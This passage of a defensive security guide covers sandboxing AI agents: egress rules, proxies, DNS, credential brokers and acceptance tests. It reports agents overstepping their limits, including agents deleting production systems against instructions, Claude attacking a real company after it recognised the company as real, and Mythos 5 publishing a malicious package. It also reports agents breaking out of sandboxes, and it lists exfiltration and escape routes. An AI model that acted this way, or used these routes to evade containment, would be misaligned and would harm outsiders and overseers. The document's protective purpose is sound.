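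Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. Vendors usually block the agent from sending data out, but Willison warns that there are almost unlimited ways to send it, including loading an image or showing the user a link to click. He also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of injections. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

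Other harms remain whichever element the team removes:

| Element removed | How a team can remove it | Harm that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Give the agent only public or invented data | The agent attacks outsiders or runs up costs |
| Untrusted content | Let the agent read only material that the company wrote and reviewed | A dishonest user directs a theft, or the agent exceeds its scope |
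| A way to send data out | Refuse outgoing connections | The agent deletes or changes things within its reach |

*「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarises several cases of the last kind that Docker collected. Claude Code deleted a user's home folder while tidying up an old project. An agent from the software company Replit erased a live database even though the user had told it 11 times, in capital letters, not to make changes. Blocking uploads would not have prevented the damage in either case, because it did not depend on data leaving.

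A team can also divide the three capabilities among several agents. In Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026), the company's president describes doing this. His research agent can browse the open internet but has no source code, production credentials or programming tools. His coding agent has those tools but can contact only a short list of services. The split works only if somebody checks what passes between the agents, because a report from the research agent is untrusted content for the coding agent.

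### Refuse all egress

The network design starts with a rule that blocks all egress, or outgoing traffic. The rule should be on the host or in the surrounding network, where the agent can't change it. It has to cover more than TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. Data can also leave through UDP, which carries most name lookups, and ICMP, which carries test and error messages such as pings. Docker's sandboxes block ICMP and, by default, outgoing UDP.

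A network rule can also stop applying without anyone noticing. *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of security flaws in the product, includes a flaw in which Docker applied the ICMP block only when it created a network. If Docker's background service restarted while a sandbox existed, the sandbox could then send ICMP traffic to any address. Teams should therefore retest the block after restarts and updates.

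At this stage almost every task fails, because the agent can't contact its model, install a package or download code. Teams usually run a few typical tasks in a test environment and log each refused connection, which gives them a first draft of the allowlist.

### List what the task needs

The draft allowlist needs editing because some of the refused connections may have been unnecessary. Coding tools often try to send usage statistics or check for updates, and the task can usually finish without either. Each remaining entry should specify a destination, a port and a reason, and have an owner who can say when to remove it.

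Broad allowlist entries remove much of the protection. In Docker's rules, `*.example.com` permits every name one level below that domain, and `**.example.com` permits names at any depth. On a cloud storage service, such a pattern may include addresses that belong to other customers. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* reports Docker's warning that blocking traffic by default with a long allowlist is closer to permitting everything than it looks.

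A narrow list of allowed sites often breaks package installation. Some packages download extra files from other websites while installing, so allowing only the package registry is not enough. The team can put those files in an internal store or build them into the sandbox's starting image.

Docker's president points out that developers notice at once when a rule is too strict, but don't notice excessive access until there is an incident. Teams are therefore tempted to keep adding exceptions. It helps to give each exception an expiry date. Keeping a separate list for each type of task also helps, so that an exception for one agent does not apply to all of them.

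### Route traffic through a proxy the agent cannot reconfigure

A proxy can check each request against the allowlist if the agent can't bypass it. Many programs find their proxy through an environment variable such as `https_proxy`, which an agent can change inside its own sandbox, so the firewall must drop any connection that doesn't go through the proxy. The proxy's rules and logs should be outside the sandbox and outside every folder mounted in it.

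Filters built into the agent's own software are weaker than external ones. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code from developer* describes two flaws that undermined network restrictions in coding-agent sandboxes and recommends additional controls outside the agent's process.

Docker runs two kinds of proxy on the host. Programs that follow the proxy setting use a forward proxy, while a transparent proxy intercepts traffic from the rest. Both enforce the network policy, but only the forward proxy adds credentials. A program that ignores the setting may therefore reach a permitted service but fail to sign in, which can look like a problem with the password.

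Protocols other than HTTP also need extra configuration. Docker's sandboxes block outgoing SSH connections unless a rule allows the exact address and port. For Git, switching from SSH to HTTPS is often simpler than adding a rule.

A proxy can allow downloads and block uploads only if it decrypts HTTPS traffic. The sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, but some programs accept only the original service's certificate. The team can exempt those services from decryption, though the proxy can then filter them only by name. Even when the proxy decrypts traffic and blocks upload requests, a program can send data out by putting it in the address of a download request.

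### Control name lookups

An agent can send data out by encoding it in the domain names it looks up, so the allowlist has to cover DNS. Docker's sandboxes once applied the allowlist to web requests but not to DNS lookups, which the sandbox's DNS server forwarded to the host unchecked. A program could therefore send data to an attacker's domain even though it could not open a connection to it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 up to but not including 0.33.0 as affected. Docker's resolver now enforces the network policy.

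The sandbox should use only an internal resolver that answers for permitted names, and the firewall should block all other resolvers, including those that use DNS over HTTPS, which hides lookups in ordinary web traffic. A stricter option is to give the sandbox no outside name service. Programs can instead send a website's name to a forward proxy, which looks up the address. Programs that must look up the address themselves will fail unless the team reconfigures them or adds individual names to the internal resolver.

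A DNS filter also does not stop connections made directly to an IP address, because they require no lookup. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot. The firewall and proxy should therefore check every connection themselves, regardless of the resolver's answer. The proxy should also refuse a permitted name that leads to an internal address, because whoever controls the name can change where it points.

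### Block cloud metadata services

A machine in the cloud can usually get information about itself from a metadata service, which is at 169.254.169.254 on several large cloud platforms. This information may include temporary credentials for the machine's cloud identity, and in many set-ups any program on the machine can request them. The intruding agents at Hugging Face reached cloud metadata during the July break-in.

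The host's firewall should block this address for the sandbox. The proxy should refuse it too, because a proxy on a cloud machine could otherwise fetch that machine's credentials for the agent. The team can also give the host and the proxy machine identities with very few permissions.

Once the block is in place, programs that look for cloud credentials automatically will report that they found none. If the task needs cloud access, the team should supply a separate identity for it. Removing the block for one command is risky because the agent would receive all the machine's permissions, not just those the command needs.

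### Use a separate segment and cloud account

A network segment is a part of a network that can exchange traffic with other parts only through a firewall. Agents should have their own segment, with no route to office computers or live systems. Agents normally don't need to contact one another, and Docker's sandboxes can't communicate with each other directly.

Running agents in a separate cloud account limits what a stolen cloud credential can do. By default, an identity in the agents' account has no rights in the production account, so a mistake in one permission rule is less likely to expose customer data. Spending limits on the account can also contain an agent that starts hundreds of machines.

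Keeping agents in a separate account cuts them off from test databases, internal libraries and shared build tools. Teams can copy invented or anonymised data into the agents' account and publish approved libraries there. They should avoid connecting the two networks or letting an agent take on a role in the production account, since either would remove much of the separation. They should also check shared sign-in systems and package proxies, which often serve both accounts.

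### Direct and transitive reach

A firewall's rules show a sandbox's direct reach, which is every destination it may contact. They do not show its transitive reach, which also includes every destination that those services can contact on its behalf:

transitive reach = permitted services + everything reachable through them

A sandbox with three permitted services can be drawn as a graph with five nodes. These are the sandbox, a package proxy, a code host, a model provider and the internet, which here means any address the team has not approved.

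```
sandbox → package proxy
sandbox → code host
sandbox → model provider
```

If none of the three services can contact the internet for the sandbox, the direct and transitive reach are the same. Now suppose that an administrator lets the package proxy fetch files from any address:

```
package proxy → internet
```

The sandbox's firewall still allows direct connections to only three services, but an agent that can control the proxy's requests can now use them to reach the whole internet. GitLab's general rule is that a workload that can take over a destination on its allowlist can also reach everything that destination can reach.

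The next table makes further changes to the same graph, one after another.

| Change | Direct reach | Routes to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Three services with no onward connections | 3 services | None |
| The package proxy may fetch from any address | 3 services | 1, through the proxy |
| The code host runs build jobs with internet access | 3 services | 2 |
| The model provider offers a tool that opens web pages | 3 services | 3 |
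| The team limits the proxy to approved registries | 3 services | 2, through the code host and model provider |

Fixing the package proxy is worthwhile, but the agent can still reach the internet until the team closes every route. The team could close the other two by running build jobs without internet access and turning off the provider's web tool.

Some routes are easier than others. The agent may need only its normal permission to submit code to start a build job, whereas misusing the package proxy may require a software flaw. Such flaws are common. A survey summarised by the security newsletter tl;dr sec found that almost every package tool it examined had at least half of the listed types of bug. Those types include requests to addresses chosen by an attacker and weak checks on administrative functions.

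The team should also trace incoming data, because untrusted content can arrive through a permitted service. For example, a stranger's comment on a public project can reach the agent through the code host. If the agent can also publish on that host, and private code is stored there, this one service supplies all three of Willison's elements.

### Limit what a permitted service can do

Docker acknowledges that its sandboxes cannot fix a vulnerable service that the agent is allowed to contact, so the team has to protect that service separately. GitLab recommends the following measures in addition to monitoring the proxy's traffic.

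Machines that only download packages should have no access to the proxy's administrative paths. A separate gateway in front of the proxy is the best place to enforce this, because an agent that gains administrator rights on the proxy can remove a block configured there. Machines that publish packages need more access, so they should use a different address and identity.

The proxy should be able to contact only the registries it serves. Then, even an agent that takes full control of the proxy can't use it to reach the wider internet. Some registries send downloads through a content-delivery network, so the team may have to allow that network's addresses too.

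If untrusted code can contact an internal service, the team should secure that service as though it were on the public internet. This means installing updates promptly, giving each client a separate identity and storing no powerful credentials on the machine.

Of these measures, limiting the proxy's outbound traffic depends least on finding every flaw in advance. OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody had reported, so installing updates promptly would not have stopped them. Even with this limit, an agent that controls the proxy could alter packages before other machines install them, so sandboxes should not share a package proxy with the systems that build released software.

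### One identity with few permissions

Network rules can't separate good requests from bad ones if both go to the same permitted service. According to @IT's summary of Docker's cases, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a small bug in a cost-reporting service in December 2025 when it decided to delete the production environment and rebuild it. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and the service was down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's China regions. An agent that manages cloud systems has to contact the cloud provider, so its account's permissions mattered more here than the firewall.

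An agent's separate identity should give it access only to the project and operations its task requires. An agent that proposes code changes may need to read one repository and create a branch, but not to approve its own change or delete the repository.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but that may still be too long. Researchers at Stony Brook University put decoy keys in public container images, which are packaged copies of software. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first 100 images, the median time before somebody used the Amazon key was 51 seconds. A one-hour token would have been valid for about 70 times that long.

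Restricted permissions did better in the same study. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had them, and nobody used those keys to run a model. This shows that restricting a key can take away its resale value, but not that thieves would ignore a restricted key that gave access to something valuable, because the bots also had unrestricted keys to choose from.

Short lifetimes also interrupt long tasks, because a token may expire halfway through a build. Giving the agent a longer-lived token or the means to renew its own would solve this but remove most of the protection. It is safer to let software outside the sandbox renew the token.

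### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is software outside the sandbox that adds a secret to an approved request. The agent can use the service without seeing the password or key. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker built into the forward proxy on the host:

1. The developer stores the real key in the host's password store.
2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`.
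3. The agent sends a request that contains the placeholder or no key at all.
4. The proxy checks whether the destination belongs to a service for which it has a credential.
5. If so, it writes the real key into the request and forwards it.

The broker can also fetch secrets from a password manager. By default, it keeps each one for 55 minutes before fetching it again. The placeholder in the sandbox stays the same when the real token changes, so a long task can continue. In a test described by DZone, an agent made dozens of authenticated requests even though a search of its environment variables found no keys.

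Keeping the real key out of the sandbox also prevents an agent from accidentally copying it into source code, a log or a commit message. According to @IT, GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub commits in 2025. Commits made with AI assistance leaked secrets at more than twice the rate of those written by people alone.

A credential left out of the agent's instructions can still be exposed if it is stored anywhere in the sandbox. In April 2026 a researcher found that the sandbox service Daytona kept a user's API credential in the memory of a process inside the sandbox. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that its standard image gave users administrator rights without a password. Anyone with a shell could therefore read the credential and impersonate the account that had started the sandbox. Daytona fixed the problem the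 same day.

A broker does not stop an agent from misusing a credential while the agent is connected. For example, Docker's sandboxes can use the host's SSH agent by default. An SSH agent is a program, not an AI system, that holds private keys and signs requests with them. Code in the sandbox can't copy a key, but it can use the SSH agent to sign in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules permit. The developer should turn off this access for tasks that don't need it, and otherwise load only a key made for the task.

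Two of Docker's defaults are also worth checking. Docker makes stored secrets for services available to every sandbox unless the developer ties them to a specific one. Third-party kits (packages of tools and settings for an agent) can receive credentials without a recorded approval if they use an older format.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw of November 2026

Docker asks for approval before a third-party kit in the newer format can use a credential. It records the service and the domains that may receive the key. According to Docker's manual, a kit needs new approval if it later requests other domains. Because of a flaw in this step, CVE-2026-136998, Docker did not always enforce the rule. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that a malicious update to an approved kit could redirect API keys to an attacker's server.

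*请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the fault in Docker's sandbox. On later runs, Docker checked whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, but not whether the destination was one of the approved domains. If an update changed the destination, the proxy added the real key and sent it there without asking. The policy log recorded a permitted connection, but not that the request contained a key.

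The microVM worked throughout, and the agent never needed to see the key. The broker, which the developer trusted, sent the key away itself.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered the flaw, which affected 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. According to PCQuest, the demonstration used a test Anthropic credential, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. The flaw was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker released version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The new version enforces the approved destinations separately for API keys and OAuth, a sign-in method that gives a program a token instead of the user's password. If an approval lists no destinations, Docker now treats it as missing.

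Updating does not protect a key that has already leaked. SC Media advises users to review earlier approvals and to replace their keys if they find suspicious activity. Docker's policy log isn't enough to determine whether a key leaked, so the team should also list the third-party kits that ran on affected versions and check its network records for unfamiliar destinations. The model provider's usage and billing records may show whether somebody else used the key. If these records are incomplete, replacing the key is easier than investigating further.

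### What a credential broker must check

The November flaw and two others that Docker disclosed in October suggest a list of checks for any broker:

- **The destination of every request.** The broker should compare it with the domains that the user approved for that credential, not just with the name of the service.
- **Changes to the kit.** An update that requests a new destination should need new approval. If nobody is present to answer, the broker should withhold the key.
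- **Other credentials in the request.** In one October flaw, code in the sandbox could add a credential of its own, which Docker forwarded alongside the real one. Some services could then treat the request as coming from an attacker's account, which would expose any data in it. The privacy router in OpenShell, a sandbox by the chip company NVIDIA, removes credentials supplied by the agent before it adds the real key.
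- **The reply.** Signing in through OAuth produces new tokens, and the broker has to hide them from the sandbox. In the other October flaw, Docker distinguished between capital and small letters when deciding which replies to hide, although internet names do not. A differently written name could therefore bring real tokens into the sandbox.
- **The operation.** A domain may offer both harmless and destructive functions. Docker's president uses separate brokers on the host that permit only chosen operations, so an agent can query a service without gaining access to everything the account can do.
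- **The record.** The log should show which credential the broker used, for which sandbox and destination, without recording the secret itself.

### Network and credential settings for three environments

The right settings depend on the work. For the laptop assistant, the build agent and the cyber evaluation in the previous section, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Environment | Permitted destinations | Credentials |
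|---|---|---|
| Assistant on a developer's laptop | The model provider, one code host and a package proxy | A broker adds the model key and a token for the current repository |
| Agent that builds outsiders' code | The model provider and a package proxy reserved for untrusted builds | A broker adds a model key with a spending limit; the sandbox can't publish or deploy anything |
| Evaluation of a model with strong cyber skills | The simulated targets and a relay that forwards requests only to the model | The relay adds a key made for that run; the sandbox contains only invented credentials |

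The evaluation has no package proxy because staff install the tools beforehand. If a test needs one, they should give it a private proxy with a fixed set of packages and no outgoing connection, and delete that proxy after the run.

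## How isolation fails and how to test it

A sandbox can look sound on paper and still let an agent do harm. The known failures fall into five classes:

- The team did not configure the boundary as its documents described.
- A permitted service gave the agent a way out.
- A trusted program outside the sandbox acted on a file that the agent wrote.
- The shared kernel or the virtual-machine software had a flaw.
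- The agent did harm with access that the team had properly given it.

Each class needs a different countermeasure. A stronger virtual machine, for instance, does nothing about an internet connection that somebody left open.

### The boundary did not match its description

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own cyber tests for agents that had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The test environments came from Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.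 The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
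- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. The model had considered that the registry might be real, but decided that it was not, partly because the systems showed the year 2026.
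- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Irregular's environment caused similar incidents with other developers' models. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mismap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Google's statements that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real, that the incidents caused no damage, and that Google did not consider them misalignment. The News reports that, according to Meta, a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access and the model exploited a flaw in an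 outside service.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario. The company normally checks that a fictional name does not match a real company or website, but here it missed a little-known domain. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring was difficult because these tests are meant to include attacks, and existing tools flagged most of the legitimate ones. People had also made different assumptions about the set-up. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

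The main countermeasure is to check the boundary from inside the environment. One request from the test machine to an outside server would have exposed the open connection before the first run. Anthropic says that validating every internet path and monitoring the logs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The team and its supplier should also agree in writing on what the environment permits. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that customers should be able to find out months later whether their runs used a faulty configuration, which requires a record of each run.

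Irregular also wants to recheck fictional names before every run, because people register new domains all the time. That would catch the shared company name but not the PyPI package, because nobody owned the package name until Mythos 5 registered it. Names that nobody can register are safer. Internet standards reserve the endings `.test`, `.example` and `.invalid` for such purposes. Public package registries generally have no equivalent, so the test needs a private registry that cannot pass requests on to the public one.

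According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic has since added a second barrier, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Companies make the same kind of mistake in environments they run themselves. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that a misconfigured DNS server allowed an OpenAI agent to get online during training on 20 September. OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks.

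### A permitted service gave a way out

An allowlist limits what the sandbox contacts directly, but a permitted service may pass requests on, as OpenAI's package proxy did in July. OpenAI then reduced the connections from its training environments, keeping some for metrics, logging and authentication. It also had its own agents attack those environments. The agents found flaws in almost every remaining service, and these flaws gave them limited forms of internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

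A review can easily overlook these support services, because few people think of a log collector as a route to the internet. The team should list them and ask whether the sandbox has to contact each one. It can often remove the connection:

- For logging, the sandbox writes records to a virtual disk, and software outside collects them.
- For metrics, the host measures the virtual machine's processor and memory use from outside.
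- For authentication, a credential broker signs in on the agent's behalf, so the agent never contacts the sign-in service.

Some risk remains because the broker and the collector still process data that the agent wrote. They should have no route to the internet beyond what the task requires.

OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network rules and informed the vendors. During training, its most capable models now use a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. TechCentral.ie notes that OpenAI still considers complete isolation not feasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

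### A trusted program outside acted on the agent's file

Over several months, Pillar Security found that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could escape their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran (The Next Web, *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*).

The simplest countermeasure is to make configuration paths read-only, including those for Git hooks and editor tasks. The block has to cover new files too, because an agent that can't edit a settings file may still create one. It should also prevent the agent from renaming a parent folder. The list of protected paths goes out of date whenever a tool starts to read a new file, so the team has to review it after updates.

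A second measure is to review files before they leave the agent's private clone. A program outside the sandbox lists everything that changed, including hidden files, links, file permissions and files that Git ignores. It can reject links that lead outside the project and hold back any change to a configuration file until a person approves it. The remaining changes go through ordinary code review. Reviewers will not read thousands of generated lines with equal care, so the program should flag the few files that other software might execute.

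The most dependable measure is to stop code from running automatically outside the sandbox, because this works even if nobody recognises the dangerous file. Many editors have a restricted mode that displays a project without running its tasks or loading its settings. Developers can open the agent's work in that mode and run builds and tests in a fresh sandbox. This is less convenient, since features such as code completion may depend on the project's own tools. A team that turns these features back on for a reviewed project should turn them off again when the agent makes further changes.

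### The shared kernel or virtual-machine software had a flaw

SandboxEscapeBench, a public benchmark, measures whether language models can break out of containers with known weaknesses, and its developers found that some can. TechCentral.ie reports that in OpenAI's own attack exercise, some models escaped from microVMs by combining several flaws, while others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating the timing of shared hardware.

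OpenAI contributed security patches to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Moby (the open-source project behind Docker) and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Other teams benefit only after they install the patched versions, so they have to update the host's kernel and virtual-machine software as well as the image in which the agent works. They can also remove virtual devices that the task does not use, since each one adds code that an agent could attack. They can put sensitive runs on dedicated physical machines to prevent messages from passing through shared hardware.

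A team can test what would happen after an escape from the sandbox, even though it can't test for the undiscovered flaws that might allow one. A tester starts on the host with the same rights as the virtual machine's monitor program, then tries to reach credentials, other sandboxes and the company network. If the tester finds a cloud key on the host, a single kernel flaw could expose the cloud account.

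### The agent did harm with access it was given

AISI's incident in July belongs to this class, because staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), they did this to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming most of its work around the start of October, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments.

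The first countermeasure is to ask whether the task needs internet access. Irregular argues that some tests are less realistic without it, because real attackers use the internet. A stored copy of the web keeps some of that realism, since the agent can still look things up, but the team cannot use it to see how the agent would deal with live services. The team has to decide whether finding that out is worth the risk to outsiders, who have not agreed to take part.

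If the access has to stay, the team can limit the damage an agent could do with it. For example, the team can cap the number of records the agent may delete, add a delay before a deletion becomes final, and require a person's approval for anything that reaches an outside party. Backups should be under a different account. The instructions should also name the systems that are out of bounds. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if its prompt had explained the scope clearly, but the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards alone.

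### The acceptance test

An acceptance test is a set of checks that an environment must pass before an agent may use it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on training and evaluating highly capable agents, recommends that both people and AI systems test the controls before deployment. It recommends using AI testers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. A script is therefore the best first tester, because it does exactly what its author wrote. The test has five steps.

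1. **List the forbidden actions.** Take them from the written scope, the network rules and the list of protected files. Include actions that everyone assumes are impossible.
2. **Attempt each one from inside.** Use the account, tools and settings that the agent will have. Each probe should be harmless even if it succeeds.
3. **Confirm both the refusal and the alert.** Check the log at the destination as well as the error message in the sandbox.
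4. **Place canaries.** Put false credentials, files and addresses where no task should lead.
5. **Repeat after every change.** This includes updates, restarts and new exceptions to the network rules.

The following probes cover most of the controls in a typical environment. The team should own every test server, domain and record that the probes use.

| Forbidden action | Harmless probe | Evidence of refusal |
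|---|---|---|
| Contact an unapproved server | Request a blank page from a test server, by name and by IP address | The test server receives nothing |
| Send data through name lookups | Look up a random name under a test domain | The domain's DNS server receives nothing |
| Reach the internet through a permitted service | Ask the package proxy to fetch a file from the test server | The test server receives nothing from the proxy |
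| Obtain the host's cloud credentials | Contact the metadata address without saving the reply | No reply arrives |
| Read files outside the workspace | Open a marker file in the home folder | The read fails |
| Change files that run outside | Create an empty file in a protected path | The file does not exist afterwards |
| Control the host's container service | Ask the service for its version number | No service answers |
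| Destroy shared data | Try to delete a dummy record with the agent's identity | The record remains |

An error message in the sandbox is weak evidence that the isolation works. A web request may fail after the name lookup has carried data out, and only the DNS server for the test domain would show this. A request can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as the test server being switched off. The team should also run each network probe from an unrestricted machine, where it ought to succeed.

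A test still fails if the sandbox blocks the probe without raising an alert, because an agent could keep testing the boundary for days before anybody noticed. If the probe succeeds and raises an alert, the team would learn of the breach only after it happened. The alert has to identify the sandbox and reach a person, so testers should measure the time from the probe until somebody on duty acknowledges the alert.

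The test should include the emergency stop. Testers start a harmless task with several child processes, order a stop and check that every process ends, that the credentials no longer work and that the logs survive. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US agencies want operators to verify monitors, logs, egress allowlists and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents after an incident.

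Testing should also confirm that normal work still runs in the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks an ordinary build, developers will ask for exceptions, and an exception granted in a hurry can undo a control that had already passed its test.

Canaries can detect escapes by routes that the testers didn't think of. Any use of a false cloud key stored on the host, where the sandbox can't read it, suggests that the boundary has failed. A false key inside the sandbox, in a folder that no task uses, reveals an agent that searches for credentials while it is still contained. The two keys need different alerts because they call for different responses. Each canary should grant no access to anything real, and testers should trigger it once to check that the alert works. An agent may recognise a canary and leave it alone, or escape by a route that has none, so a lack of alerts does not prove that the boundary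 is intact.

Time pressure affects how often a team will repeat these tests. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. A team can run a short script before every series to check internet access, name lookups and the stop control, and run the full test after each change. It should save the results with the software versions and network rules in use.

Once the script passes, people can look for routes it does not cover, and so can an AI system in a suitably closed environment. Any route they find should become a new probe.

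### What a pass proves

Even a long series of clean trials leaves some doubt. Suppose that a team runs 100 independent trials and sees no failures. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the value of *p* in:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

After 100 clean trials in a row, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 100 clean trials would happen less than 5% of the time. For larger numbers of trials, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so a team needs about 300 clean trials to bring it down to 1% and about 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%.

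The bound applies only to the behaviour the team tested. The team learns nothing about the package proxy from one hundred failed attempts to contact an unapproved server. It also learns little about an agent that looks for a weakness and then uses it every time.

The trials have to be independent, too. A firewall rule that blocks an address once will normally block it 99 more times, so the repeats add little to the first trial. Repetition is useful where the result can vary, for example if the firewall rules sometimes load a moment after the sandbox starts, if alerts get lost when the system is busy, or if an agent chooses a different approach in each run.

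Irregular's figures show why a team should test the boundary directly instead of waiting for an agent to cross it. If agents left the simulation in one run in 10,000, a trial of 100 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including such a run. But the internet connection was open regardless of what the agent did, so a single network probe in an affected environment would have found it.

### Layers that fail together

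Teams often add a second layer because they cannot prove that the first one is perfect. If a firewall and a proxy each fail in 1% of runs, and the failures are independent, both fail in:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of runs

That is one run in 10,000. The calculation is wrong if one event can disable both layers.

Consider an invented case in which a single administrator token can change the settings of both the firewall and the proxy. In 0.5% of runs, a mistake leaves the token where the agent can read it, and the agent uses it to open both. In the other runs, each layer fails independently about 0.5% of the time. For 10,000 runs the average results are:

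| | Runs | Firewall fails | Proxy fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the token | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The agent cannot read the token | 9,950 | 50 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | About 50 |

Each layer still fails in 1% of runs, so testing the firewall and the proxy separately would not reveal the problem. But both fail together in about 0.5% of runs, 50 times the rate from the first calculation. A third layer would hardly help if the same token controlled it.

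To find such links, the team can list what each pair of layers shares, including credentials, administrators, host machines and software. It should then give each layer its own credential and check that the firewall's credential can't change the proxy. The team can also switch off one layer in a closed environment and repeat the probes to see whether the other layer works on its own.

The Irregular incidents had a common cause of this kind. A model's own caution can act as a layer of protection, and the research model at Anthropic stopped once it knew that its target was real. But Claude's instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access. The network boundary was missing, and the false statement also gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

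The developers also depended on the same supplier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular argues that the disclosures are not materially separate incidents, because they come from one underlying issue. A critic quoted by The Record replied that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. Both points matter for a risk estimate. The number of victims measures the harm, but incidents that several developers had with one faulty environment are not independent evidence of how often test environments fail.

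### Better construction and unknown flaws

One view is that better-built sandboxes would have prevented the 2026 incidents. Irregular believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, and it has told reporters that there was no sandbox escape. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Good evidence supports both claims. The connection was already open, and Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. AISI staff had also given their agents a connection, and a faulty DNS configuration let OpenAI's agent get online in September.

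However, these cases can't show that the models would have stayed inside a well-built sandbox, because an agent with an open connection doesn't need to look for an unknown flaw. The July intrusion at Hugging Face involved an unknown flaw, and OpenAI's later exercise found more after the company had reduced its connections. Irregular itself accepts that existing safeguards may not be enough as models become stronger.

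OpenAI's exercise also has limits as evidence. The company told its strongest models to break out and let them use hundreds of billions of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The result shows that such flaws exist and that models can find them when told to search and given enough tokens, but not how often an agent would find one while fixing a bug. OpenAI also says that its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but there are no published figures that outsiders could use to check this.

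An ordinary company should check its configuration first, because misconfiguration accounts for most of the known incidents and a team can check for it in an afternoon. A laboratory that tests its strongest models with the safeguards off also needs to plan for unknown flaws. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities frequently, and OpenAI now requires its boundaries to hold against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports. An acceptance test cannot show that a boundary meets this standard, because it covers only the routes somebody has thought of. The laboratory can still reduce the number of services and devices an agent can attack, keep valuable credentials off the host, and make sure staff can use a system the agent cannot reach to cut the power or the network.

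## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills reached the internet through flaws in a package proxy they were permitted to use, and broke into Hugging Face. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents get online as early as May, and later alerts gave the company further chances to stop them. OpenAI and Hugging Face have published accounts, and researchers from two outside organisations have examined many of the agents' records.

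### How OpenAI meant to isolate the agents

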